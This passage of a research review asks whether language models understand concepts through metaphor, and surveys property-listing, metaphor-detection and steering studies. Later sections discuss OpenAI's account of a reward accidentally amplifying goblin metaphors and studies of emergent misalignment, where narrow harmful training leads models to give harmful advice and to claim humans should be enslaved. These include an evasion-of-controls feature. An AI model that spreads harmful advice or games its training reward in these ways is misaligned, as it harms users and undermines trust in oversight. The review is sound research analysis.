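| | Internal states | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

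The last column matters because a model could produce the right mixture overall but attach it to the wrong words, for example by listing emotions for *theory* and objects for *grief*. For each category, the researchers correlated the model's share of answers with people's share across all the nouns, then averaged the four results:

mean r = (r_sensorimotor + r_internal + r_social + r_verbal) / 4

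A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The ceiling is the correlation expected between two separate groups of people. The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.375. In the second study, models wrote five clues to help a partner guess the word. The best model reached 0.37 on abstract words, against a ceiling of 0.92. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models' answers were more similar to each other than to people's.

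The gap remained after several changes to the procedure. Asking for eight or twelve properties instead of four made little difference. Telling models to recall personally experiencing the concept made the match worse, while asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of improved Claude Opus 4.6's match from 0.27 to 0.34. When two of the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01.

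Training a model to be an assistant seems to explain part of the gap. Two base models, trained only to predict text, reached 0.41 and 0.45, compared with 0.37 and 0.36 for the assistant versions given the same prompt. The base models needed three worked examples to follow the task, and these may have influenced their answers. Even so, the 0.38 limit applies only to models with assistant training.

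A control in the study by Chlapanis and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. For concrete nouns, the models' correlations in the second study ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, and the human ceiling was again 0.92. Concrete nouns were easier, but the gap was still large, so part of the gap probably comes from how models respond to a request for a list.

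The categories also make the results harder to apply to metaphor. "Verbal association" combines loosely related things, such as "sun" for sympathy, with abstract properties that describe the concept. For an elusive failure, "intermittent" and "evades detection" would both count as verbal associations, although they describe the fault well. A high share of verbal associations therefore doesn't show that a model knows only which words tend to occur together. The sensorimotor category is similarly broad. It would include both a frozen screen and a fox disappearing into a hedge, but only the fox comes from a metaphor's source domain.

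### Asking about a property directly

The same models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues named the property and asked for a rating. In a 2017 study, people had rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, using statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 nouns and three categories that the rating and listing tasks shared, the average model reached 78.4% of the human ceiling when rating and 31.8% when listing.

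Larger models did better on some ratings. Gemma 3's correlation on the sensory dimensions rose from −0.09 with 4 billion weights to 0.70 with 27 billion. Many large models still did poorly on ratings for movement. *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) had already found moderate to strong correlations between people's spatial intuitions about words and the largest models' answers, though the models tended to choose the ends of the scale.

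A model that connects sympathy with emotion when asked, but seldom lists emotions, may have stored the connection without using it in the list, or it may work out the connection only in response to the question. Similarly, most people could rate how heavy justice is from 1 to 7, even if they had never thought about its weight.

Sparse autoencoders give some evidence about which features are active in a model before it answers. Chlapanis and colleagues examined two versions of Gemma 3, with 4 and 12 billion weights. They wrote fill-in-the-blank sentences for 425 nouns and looked for features that were active just before several nouns of the same kind, such as social ones. They then prompted the model to list properties of the 751 rated nouns, recorded the features' activations just before the answer began, and compared these with people's ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation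 with the ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. Some features matched people's ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did.

Sensory, emotional and social information was available just before the model wrote its list, but it is less clear whether the model used it. The researchers steered the smaller model by fixing a feature at a high value, which increased social properties by 14.7%, internal states by 9.4% and sensorimotor properties by 5.3%. They treat this as a check that they had labelled the features sensibly, since steering overrides what the model would normally do. They did not ablate the features, which would have been a better test of whether the model's lists or ratings depend on them.

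The labels are also approximate. One feature that follows people's sensory ratings responds mainly to edible foods, and one that follows ratings for movement responds to forceful or momentous events. The 751 nouns include both concrete and abstract words, so a food feature could match the taste ratings just by being active for actual foods. Such a match would not show whether *justice* or *deadlock* has any sensory content.

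These results show that a model can have the right kind of information for source routing, at least for everyday nouns, but not that it uses this information to reason about abstract concepts. If models relied on sensory and emotional content for the same concepts as people do, their lists would probably match people's better, so the gap is some evidence against a human-like version of source routing. A model could still use creatures to represent faults in a way that people don't.

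The large share of verbal associations could reflect either separate senses linked only by word association or shared structure, because a model with shared structure might list "evades detection", which belongs in the same category. A new coding scheme would have to separate these cases before property lists could help to choose between the two answers.

### Concepts inferred from descriptions

An elusive failure is easier to describe than to name, and the usual names refer to a creature or a physicist. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, posted in January 2025 and later published in PNAS) presents a method that starts from descriptions instead of names. The task is a reverse dictionary. The model sees a few descriptions paired with their words, then reads a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and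 supplies the word. The activations at the end of the new description serve as the model's representation of the concept.

Llama 3 70B gave the exact word for a description 79.5% of the time with one example in the prompt and 89.5% of the time with 24. In another test, the researchers included in the prompt the same description they were going to ask about, paired with a wrong label such as a random string. When that was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly ignored the wrong label and gave the right word, so it was doing more than looking up the description in its prompt.

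Xu and colleagues then compared the representations with one another. The pattern of similarities between concepts stayed nearly the same when the examples in the prompt changed, and it matched people's judgements fairly well. Its correlation with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. The representations could also predict how people rate animals for speed or size. They were worse at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out, especially when people chose by colour or texture. They were correct 52% of the time, and disagreement between people limits the best possible score to about 68%.

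Xu and colleagues measured something different from *The Grounding Gap*, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. *The Grounding Gap* scored what models wrote about abstract nouns. Xu and colleagues read the similarities from the model's activations, and their detailed comparisons with people mostly concern objects. They extended the word-guessing task to concepts that varied in concreteness, but they leave a fuller study of abstract concepts to future work. They also caution that models "do not necessarily draw on these representations during typical text generation".

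Using their method, a researcher could give the model a plain description of the elusive weekly failure and check whether its representation is closer to those for foxes and fugitives or to those for loose wires and worn switches. If it were close to *fugitive*, the model would be less likely to have separate senses of "elusive", because a shared word couldn't explain the similarity. But a model could also place faults and fugitives together because both evade detection, so the test wouldn't distinguish source routing from shared structure.

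### Recognising metaphors

Researchers have also asked models to identify metaphors, which requires some knowledge of source domains. Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan (2024), in *SCIENCE IS EXPLORATION*, gave three OpenAI models a procedure that linguists use for this task. The models had to decide whether each word in a sentence has a more basic meaning in other contexts, such as one that is older, more concrete, or more closely tied to the body. For example, *demolished* in "I demolished his argument" has the more basic meaning of tearing down a building.

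The best model, GPT-4o, correctly labelled 94% of the non-literal uses in a set of newspaper sentences but only 54% of the literal ones, because it labelled too many uses as metaphors. The researchers also checked 100 sentences from Lakoff and Johnson's 1980 book by hand. GPT-4o found all the metaphors in 74% of these sentences and gave a plausible basic meaning for every metaphor in 65%, according to the summary in *Metaphor identification using large language models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The book is famous, so the model's training data may well have included discussions of these very sentences.

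All three models had trouble with small words. They missed that *in* is metaphorical in the phrase "in the center of my field of vision", where Lakoff and Johnson treat the visual field as a container. Programming has many similar phrases, such as a value *in* a variable or a program stuck *in* a loop, so a test that relied on models to find technical metaphors would probably miss many of them.

Later tests mostly report an *F1 score*, which combines precision P (how many of the words a model flags are really metaphorical) with recall R (how many of the metaphorical words it finds):

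F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Fuoli and colleagues trained models on film reviews that people had annotated, and reached a median F1 of 0.79 on whole texts. Many of the remaining disagreements with the human annotations were in areas where metaphor researchers also disagree. In *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types*, Leto, Das and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B scored 0.82 on a public collection of labelled sentences without extra training. To check whether the model had memorised the labels, they also tested it on tweets that nobody had labelled for metaphor before, and its score fell to 0.64. Memorisation could explain the drop, but tweets may be harder, and the second score came from only 100 examples labelled by one expert.

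Naming the source domain is harder than noticing a metaphor. In *Not all ANIMALs are equal*, Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 to choose one of 99 source domains for each metaphor. Each model was right 52.8% of the time, while a much smaller model trained for the task reached 83.8%. Some errors must have been near misses, since the list contained both *battle* and *war*. Newer models would probably do better.

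The same researchers asked Claude which kinds of water metaphor liberals and conservatives used in a collection of tweets about immigration. As a control, they repeated the question with tweets that were unlikely to contain any water metaphors, and got nearly the same answer. Some of the quotations Claude gave as evidence had nothing to do with water, and others weren't in the tweets at all. Claude already knew that people often describe immigration as a flood, so it could describe the metaphor without finding it in the tweets. A model asked how programmers think about elusive failures could likewise produce a good account of gremlins from general knowledge.

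Models can also do well on tests of metaphor understanding for reasons unrelated to metaphor. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) tested seven models on whether one sentence follows from another, using metaphors such as *devouring* a book. If the metaphors were the difficult part, replacing the metaphorical sentences with literal paraphrases should have helped, but Qwen2.5-72B's average accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. Most of the original datasets had been made by swapping a word or two, so the sentence and the correct conclusion shared most of their wording, and the paraphrases removed much of this overlap. Another model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed some meanings, but the paper's analysis also found that word overlap and sentence length affected accuracy more than metaphor did.

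### Putting the mapping in the prompt

If models can recognise a mapping between two domains, telling them to use one might improve their reasoning. *Conceptual Metaphor Theory as a Prompting Paradigm for Large Language Models* (Kramer, 2025) tested this on four small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts explained source and target domains, instructed the model to apply what it knew about the source to the target, and gave examples such as *time is money*. The models then answered 100 questions that involved interpreting metaphors, explaining specialised subjects, teaching difficult ideas and reading metaphorical passages. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on three criteria.

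Kramer reports that the instructions generally improved the answers, with large gains for Llama 3.2 and inconsistent results for Mistral on metaphorical passages. The average scores appear only in a chart, without a significance test. The scoring also favoured the instructions, because the judge could see which answer came from the metaphor prompt, and one of the three criteria in the teaching tasks was how effective the analogy was. A model told to use metaphors will probably do well on that criterion even if it understands the subject no better.

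The experiment also lacked a comparison with equally long instructions that asked for careful reasoning without metaphors. For the elusive failure, a better experiment would compare the useful mapping (approach quietly, so choose a less intrusive tool) with plain advice to reason step by step, and with a scrambled mapping in which the recording tool corresponds to the animal and the fault to the hunter. It should score whether the model finds the cause of the fault, not how well the model explains it. If the useful mapping led to more correct diagnoses than both alternatives, that would show that a model can reason with a metaphor when it has one.

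### Ability and habit

Even that result wouldn't show that the model uses the metaphor when nobody mentions it. A model can rewrite a bug report as a sea shanty on request because it has learned about software, ships and songs and can combine them. This doesn't show that it normally thinks about software in terms of ships. A request to explain a fault as a hunted animal may work the same way.

The request also changes what the model is processing. Once a prompt mentions a hunter and a fox, the activations will contain information about them, whether or not the model normally needs it to represent a fault. Evidence for source routing therefore has to come from tasks that describe the fault plainly and don't call for a metaphor. A model might also use a metaphor that it fails to identify when asked. For example, it might not label *in* as metaphorical but still use information about containers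 to process "in a loop", much as people use grammatical rules that they can't state.

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether models understand software concepts through metaphor. Kramer's questions about encryption and blockchain come closest, but they reward the model for producing a metaphor. A property-listing study would be easy to run, with programmers and models listing what comes to mind for *gremlin*, for *heisenbug*, and for a plain description of an elusive failure. If hiding and traps came up only after *gremlin*, word association would be enough to explain them. If they also came up after the plain description, the link would not depend on that word alone, and it would be worth looking for its source inside the model.

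## What happens when metaphors are rewarded in or removed from training

Unlike a prompt, training changes the weights a model uses for every text, so adding metaphors to training or removing them can reveal effects beyond the sentences that contain them. Two publications from 2026 provide evidence of this kind. OpenAI had accidentally rewarded creature metaphors, and researchers in Australia removed metaphors from training data.

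### The goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors with GPT-5.1. After that model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. (*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), by Wu, Li and colleagues, defines a tic as an expression that keeps recurring with only a weak connection to what the situation calls for.) A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

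The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where most of it came from. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, which gave the model instructions to be enthusiastic about science and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

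(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions to use playful language explain part of this difference, but not why the mentions kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected its reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The company used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers with either word.

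The audit doesn't show whether mentioning the creature caused the higher score. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways too, and those may have raised the score instead. A researcher could check by replacing the goblin with "a small problem", leaving the rest of the answer unchanged, and scoring it again.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Even so, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. A very simple change inside a model could produce this pattern. Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every candidate a score. If training adds a constant c to the score for a rare word, whatever the context, the word's probability p becomes approximately

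p′ ≈ eᶜp

With c = 0.7, for example, the probability roughly doubles everywhere. A word that was likely in playful answers and very unlikely in plain ones would remain so, but both rates would roughly double. OpenAI reports no activation measurements, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened or whether the change began earlier in the model's processing.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often. Some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and the next model learns the tic from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The loop would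 explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added a written instruction for Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or several other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted the instruction on his blog on 28 April.

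### Guesses from outside

By the day before OpenAI published its explanation, the Codex instruction had spread on social media and people were guessing at the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (Bowman, 2026), a LessWrong post, collected some of the guesses. Scott Alexander, a blogger, suspected that a few of the people who rate answers liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. Andy Ayrey pointed to the amount of training on programming. He said that good engineers talk about "cursed behaviour" when they don't yet know what is wrong, and that this might become "load bearing as a thought pattern" in the model before spreading into a wider verbal tic.

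Commenters under the post suggested old engineering slang as an explanation. One quoted an early Unix manual in which a gnome deep in the system gathers the characters the user types. Another wondered whether a tester had seen the model call faults gremlins, hadn't known the expression, and wrote the instruction to stop it. Someone replied that this wouldn't explain the pigeons, owls and raccoons.

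Bowman also tried to reproduce the habit, collecting ten answers per model for each question, and mostly failed. GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature whose name starts with G, and usually chose "garden" when asked for a favourite word that starts with *g* and ends with *n*. GPT-5.2 said "goblin" in half of its answers to the first question and eight of its ten answers to the second, although OpenAI's account doesn't single that model out. In open-ended questions about fantasy and adventure, where goblins would have fit, the five models mentioned them twice in fifty answers. Bowman concluded that the habit was probably a weak state that coding personas sometimes brought out, and that reward training was a less likely cause because its effects should have appeared in these tests.

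OpenAI's account fits Alexander's guess better than Bowman's, although it attributes the habit to the reward for one personality and doesn't say that individual raters were responsible. The tests missed the habit of using creatures as metaphors for something else because the prompts were for words and topics. If training had made everything to do with goblins more prominent in GPT-5.5, the model should have been more likely to name one when asked for a creature, but the tests didn't show this. Ten short answers can't rule out a small change, but they suggest that the habit was tied to a particular kind of writing.

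Engineers' slang may still have contributed. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already writes at least occasionally, and a model trained on engineers' text has seen many mentions of gremlins. In that case, the model would have picked up these creatures from slang, and the reward would have made it mention them more often.

### Four answers, one habit

The simplest explanation of the goblins is that training changed only the models' wording. A reward for playful answers made creature metaphors more frequent, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the models understood what the metaphors described any differently. The variety of creatures does suggest that the models had learned to choose from a category, such as small troublesome animals and sprites, and not just to repeat one word. But a model can use such a category to choose an expression without using it to work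 out what a fault is.

The other three answers remain possible because each allows a reward to change how often a metaphor appears. Ayrey's guess is a version of source routing because it gives the metaphor a role in how the model thinks about code. To test it, OpenAI could give the models from before and after the rewarded training a plain description of the weekly failure that mentions no creature. If a probe found more creature content in the later model as it read the description, and ablating that content made its diagnosis worse, the reward would have changed more than the wording.

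Counting words also limits what anyone could have noticed. The LessWrong essay *the goblins are the paperclips* (2026) points out that people caught the habit because it involved a single noun they could search for. If the same reward had also encouraged the models to describe faults as hiding or waiting for the right moment, a search for creature names would have missed those phrases, even though they borrow from the same source domain. A count of "gremlin" also includes answers that use the word in its dictionary sense of an unexplained fault, which aren't examples of the habit.

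### Poetry before harmful advice

*Emergent misalignment* is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated situations. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to make extreme claims, such as that humans should be slaves, in conversations unrelated to code.

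Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, propose that metaphors help misaligned behaviour spread from one domain to another. They extend the idea behind the crime-as-beast experiments to training data. If a model learns bad medical advice in words that also apply to computer security, it might give bad security advice too. They trained models on questions about medicine, law or security with harmful but innocent-looking answers, then tested each model on domains it hadn't trained on. They also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Another model graded each answer on a five-point scale of harm, and they counted the top two grades, *major* and *critical*, as misaligned.

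In the first experiment, they gave models extra training on 42,700 ordinary poems before the harmful advice. The comparison models went straight to the advice. Poetry made a large difference:

| Model | Test questions | Misaligned without poetry | Misaligned with poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 24.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 23.8% | 60.4% |
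| DeepSeek-R1-8B | TruthfulQA | 34.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Security | 7.0% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Medical | 24.4% | 33.8% |

Besides using metaphors, poems are short, emotional and often archaic, and they don't resemble an assistant's answers to questions. Training on a large amount of any text unlike an assistant's answers might weaken a model's earlier safety training, and the comparison models had no extra training. A third group trained on the same amount of literal prose, such as repair manuals, would have helped separate the effect of metaphors from the effect of extra training.

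Hu and colleagues ran a partial control on the smaller model, masking the metaphors they could detect in the poems and repeating the experiment. On security questions, the share of misaligned answers was 7.0% with no poetry, 12.9% with masked poetry and 16.4% with full poetry. On medical questions, it was 24.4%, 28.5% and 33.8%. Masking therefore removed 37% of the increase from poetry on security questions and 56% on medical questions. This reduction may not be due to metaphor, because they didn't test poems with the same number of random words masked. They also ran no masked-poetry control on Qwen3-32B, where the effects were largest.

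### Masking the metaphors

The second experiment has a better control. Hu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to find 49,772 metaphors in about 19,000 harmful medical answers and their questions. They masked the metaphors in one version of the data and the same number of random tokens in another, then trained a fresh copy of the model on each version. The model trained without metaphors gave fewer misaligned answers than the control on security (28.8% against 47.1%), law (19.3% against 28.0%) and TruthfulQA (15.7% against 18.3%).

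Some of these differences could be due to chance. If n is the number of test questions and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of misaligned answers, the standard error of the difference is approximately

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The tests used 400 questions each for security and law and 500 from TruthfulQA. The security difference is more than five standard errors and the legal one is almost three, but the TruthfulQA difference is only about one. DeepSeek-R1-8B showed drops of 1.8 to 4.8 points on the same three tests, all within two standard errors. Hu and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign that larger models are more sensitive to metaphor, and a smaller Qwen model also showed a smaller difference (13.3% to 10.7% on law). But Qwen3-32B went through the medical data twenty times and DeepSeek-R1-8B only ten. These standard errors also reflect only the choice of questions. Repeating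 the training with different random masks would show how much the results vary between runs.

Qwen3-32B was the model being trained, the metaphor detector and, in its original form, the grader, so a shared bias was possible. The researchers checked the grader by scoring 100 samples of the models' reasoning from each condition themselves. Their scores make the effect look larger. These are the shares rated *major* or *critical*:

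| | Model's grades | People's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 54% | 66% |
| Metaphor masking | 42% | 37% |

The automatic grader was too lenient with the random-mask model and too harsh with the other model. These errors worked against the hypothesis, so they are unlikely to explain the result, although this check would be stronger evidence if the graders had not known which model's output they were reading.

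### Metaphor or meaning

The accuracy of the masks is a bigger problem. On a standard collection of annotated text, the metaphor detector had a precision of 49% and a recall of 45%. If it did equally well on medical advice, about half of the masks covered expressions that weren't metaphors, and more than half of the real metaphors stayed in. Hu and colleagues rightly argue that missed metaphors make the experiment conservative, because a better detector would have removed more. But the false alarms mean that the experiment removed a mixture of metaphors and other expressions, and nobody knows which of them mattered.

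Metaphorical expressions also tend to carry much of a sentence's meaning. Suppose a harmful answer tells a patient, "You can bypass your doctor and double the dose." Masking the metaphor, *bypass*, removes the idea of avoiding the one person who might object. A random mask is more likely to hide *you*, *can* or *the*, which a reader could easily restore. So the model trained with metaphors masked may have seen less harmful text, and training on a plain rewording, such as "double the dose without telling your doctor", might have spread harmful behavior to other domains just as well.

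Hu and colleagues decided against replacing metaphors with literal paraphrases because a paraphrase can change a sentence's tone or meaning. Masking is worse in this respect because it deletes the metaphor's meaning. They could instead have masked literal words that are as hard to guess from the rest of the sentence as the metaphors are. The measure of this difficulty is −log p, where p is the probability a language model gives to the missing word. If the total difficulty were matched across the two datasets, any remaining difference would be much better evidence about metaphor.

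In their test of training length, misaligned answers on security questions rose from 2.27% after one pass through the medical data to 11.4% after five, 24.5% after ten and 47.1% after twenty. The metaphor-mask model's 28.8% corresponds to about twelve passes on that curve. Masking metaphors could therefore have slowed the learning of harmful advice in general, without specifically limiting its spread from medicine to security questions. The random-mask model also scored 47.1%, the same as the twenty-pass result. If that result came from a model trained on unmasked text, random masking did not reduce misalignment after twenty passes and was a very weak intervention.

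The researchers also tried to undo the damage by training a misaligned Qwen3-32B on good medical advice. After training on ten examples with the metaphors masked, 24.5% of its answers to 200 questions were still critical, compared with 16.5% when random tokens were masked instead. With fifty or a hundred examples, the difference shrank to two percentage points or less. They conclude that metaphors help both good and bad behaviour spread. A simpler explanation is that a model learns less from any advice when the most informative words are masked.

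One small test avoids this problem by changing a metaphor instead of deleting it. Hu and colleagues put good advice in the prompt, including the remark that fitness is a journey and not a two-week sprint. When they changed the journey to a voyage across the Pacific, critical answers rose from 20% to 40%. In other advice, they described pain as a dashboard's engine light instead of a "warning system", and critical answers fell from 40% to 20%. The design is good because the advice stays roughly the same while the source domain changes. But these percentages could come from as few as five questions, and an ocean voyage suggests danger even to a reader who has separate senses for every word.

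### Other explanations of the spread

Researchers who study emergent misalignment without considering metaphor have proposed other causes. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared each test question with the harmful training data before any harmful training had taken place. If h is the original model's activation vector for the question and c is the average vector for the training data, the distance is

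d = 1 − cos(h, c)

The farther a question was from the training data, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. This correlation describes averages over groups of up to twenty questions, so predictions for a single question would be less accurate.

They also found that the form of the training data strongly affects misalignment. When they rewrote bad advice and odd opinions as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Metaphor masking reduced it by 39% on security questions and 31% on legal ones. In one example, an assistant asked about music says it has "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos", and in the code version a function returns exactly that sentence. The code version still contains the metaphor, so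 the metaphor's presence wasn't enough to keep misalignment at its earlier level.

The distance between the medical data and the security questions might even explain Hu and colleagues' result. Masks change a text's activations, and masking *bypass* may move the medical data farther from the security questions than masking *the* does. Checking this would take only the original model and the two masked datasets. If distance does explain the result, metaphor could still matter, because shared metaphors could be one reason medical and security texts are close to each other.

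A second explanation is that the spread comes from *personas*, characters such as villains that a model learned to imitate from its original training text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a small set of directions that existed before the harmful training. Removing them from the activations during that training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that the researchers generated from the same content did.

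Hu and colleagues object that a persona found after training is a result of the change, not its cause. This objection is much weaker when the directions come from the model before training. In one model, Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the misalignment directions from medical advice and from insecure code (an average cosine of −0.04), which makes it less plausible that a single evil character explains both. Neither objection depends on metaphor, and removing the persona directions had a much larger effect than removing metaphors.

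### A feature for evading detection

Hu and colleagues also analysed Qwen3-32B with a sparse autoencoder, using a two-step method described by Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025). Researchers first select the features whose activations change most after harmful training. They then steer a model with each of these features in turn and grade its answers to find which features can cause the bad behaviour.

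One of the features, number 13504, is labeled "Evasion of detection or controls". Its strongest tokens include *evade*, *evasion* and *avoid*. Increasing it made the original model's answers more harmful, but manipulating it did not significantly reduce the harm in a model that had already gone through the bad training. So the feature can contribute to misalignment, but the trained model's misalignment doesn't seem to depend on it.

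Hu and colleagues connect this feature to the word *bypass*, which literally means to go around a physical obstacle, such as a blocked road. The harmful medical answers used the word as a metaphor. They say that learning from it activated the evasion feature, which then led the model to give bad advice about security. In their supporting experiment, training with metaphors masked produced a smaller increase in the features linked to misalignment across domains than training with random masks. But the experiment masked all the detected metaphors at once, so it doesn't show that *bypass* was responsible. Showing that would require masking *bypass* alone or replacing it with *avoid*.

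The label is almost the same as the first section's example of shared structure, "something that evades detection". A feature that covered medicine, security and elusive failures would be good evidence for shared structure. But *bypass* has an ordinary figurative meaning, to get around a rule or safeguard, and the feature may respond to that meaning wherever it occurs. Separate senses would then be enough to explain it. None of the seven features that Hu and colleagues list concerns roads or physical obstacles, so they show little sign of source routing.

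Testing the feature on a few sentences would help show what it represents. The sentences could describe a new road that bypasses a village, a fox that slips past the hounds, a burglar who avoids a camera, and a program that never fails while anybody is recording it. If the feature were active only for the burglar, it would represent deliberate evasion by people and have little to do with software faults. If it were active for the fox, the burglar and the program but not for the road, it would be a strong candidate for shared structure, which ablation could then confirm.

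## Internal directions for concreteness and metaphor

Hu and colleagues found their evasion feature by looking for the feature that harmful training had changed most. Other researchers first choose a property, such as how concrete a noun is, and then look for a direction in the activations along which it varies. Two 2026 studies did this, one for concreteness and one for metaphor, and both used the directions they found to steer models. Their examples are everyday phrases such as "window of opportunity" and "warm welcome", so applying the results to software faults requires extrapolation.

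### From abstract to concrete

A noun is *concrete* to the extent that it names something people can perceive. *Apple* is very concrete and *justice* is not. A concrete noun can also stand for something abstract, as *window* does in "window of opportunity". Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, studied how four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters represent this shift from concrete to abstract meaning. They used a 2014 collection of human concreteness ratings, from 1 to 5, for about 40,000 English words.

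They took 25,000 Wikipedia sentences, each containing a rated noun, and put each in a prompt with a question about how concrete the noun is in that sentence. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, not at the noun, because these models process text from left to right. In "The chain of events led to his downfall", the activations at *chain* can't reflect the later word *events*, which shows that the chain is metaphorical.

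The method for finding the direction is the *difference of means*. At each layer l, Ghosh and Jiang averaged the activations for 2,256 sentences whose nouns people had rated 4 or higher, and subtracted the average for 2,116 sentences whose nouns had ratings of 2 or lower:

wₗ = mean(concrete) − mean(abstract)

Differences in topic or sentence length mostly cancel out, provided they are equally common in both groups. The result is one vector per layer. To reduce these to a single direction, the researchers stacked them as the rows of a matrix and applied *singular value decomposition*, which finds the vector u of length one that makes this sum as large as possible:

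(w₁·u)² + (w₂·u)² + (w₃·u)² + …

If every layer's vector pointed the same way, u would point that way too. The dot product u·h is the concreteness score of any activation vector h.

GPT-5.1 wrote the test sentences, one literal and one figurative for each of 600 very concrete nouns. In one pair, a storm damages a roof and a company puts a roof on salaries. Two people checked the sentences, and Ghosh and Jiang kept 500 pairs. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen literal use gets a higher concreteness score than a randomly chosen figurative one. Guessing would give 0.5. All four models reached about 0.90 from the middle layers to the last.

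The researchers built the direction by comparing different nouns, then tested it on two uses of the same noun. This makes the result better than it may look, because recognising the word *roof* does not help distinguish a damaged roof from a roof on salaries.

Ghosh and Jiang also conclude that models compress concreteness into a single dimension in their later layers, which is harder to establish. Singular value decomposition gives more weight to longer vectors, and activations usually grow from layer to layer, so u would probably suit the later layers best even without this compression. AUROC did fall when they added a second, third and fourth direction, but they appear to have averaged the scores. Averaging a good score with a poor one lowers accuracy even if the poor one contains extra information. One direction is enough to separate most of these sentences, but the model may also represent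 concreteness in other ways.

### Metaphor, idiom and metonymy

Ghosh and Jiang then applied the direction to six collections of sentences that people had annotated for figurative language. They compared it with a classifier that used all 4,096 numbers in the activation vector and needed separate training for each collection. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages:

| Type | Collection | One direction | Trained classifier |
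|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | VUA | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| Metaphor | MUNCH | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| Idiom | MAGPIE | 95.2 | 98.5 |
| Idiom | EPIE | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| Metonymy | MetFuse | 85.7 | 96.3 |
| Metonymy | ConMeC | 60.2 | 62.6 |

The direction performed almost as well as the classifier on metaphors and idioms, even though it was not trained on them. The comparison is slightly unequal because the direction used activations from layer 20 and the classifier used those from the last layer.

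*Metonymy* means referring to something by the name of a related thing, as in "the church joined the movement", where *church* means the people who belong to it. Metonymy is figurative, but it changes the noun's concreteness less than a metaphor usually does. On MetFuse, the trained classifier did well but the single direction did much worse. This suggests the direction measures something closer to concreteness than to figurative use in general. ConMeC is less informative because even the classifier was not much better than chance.

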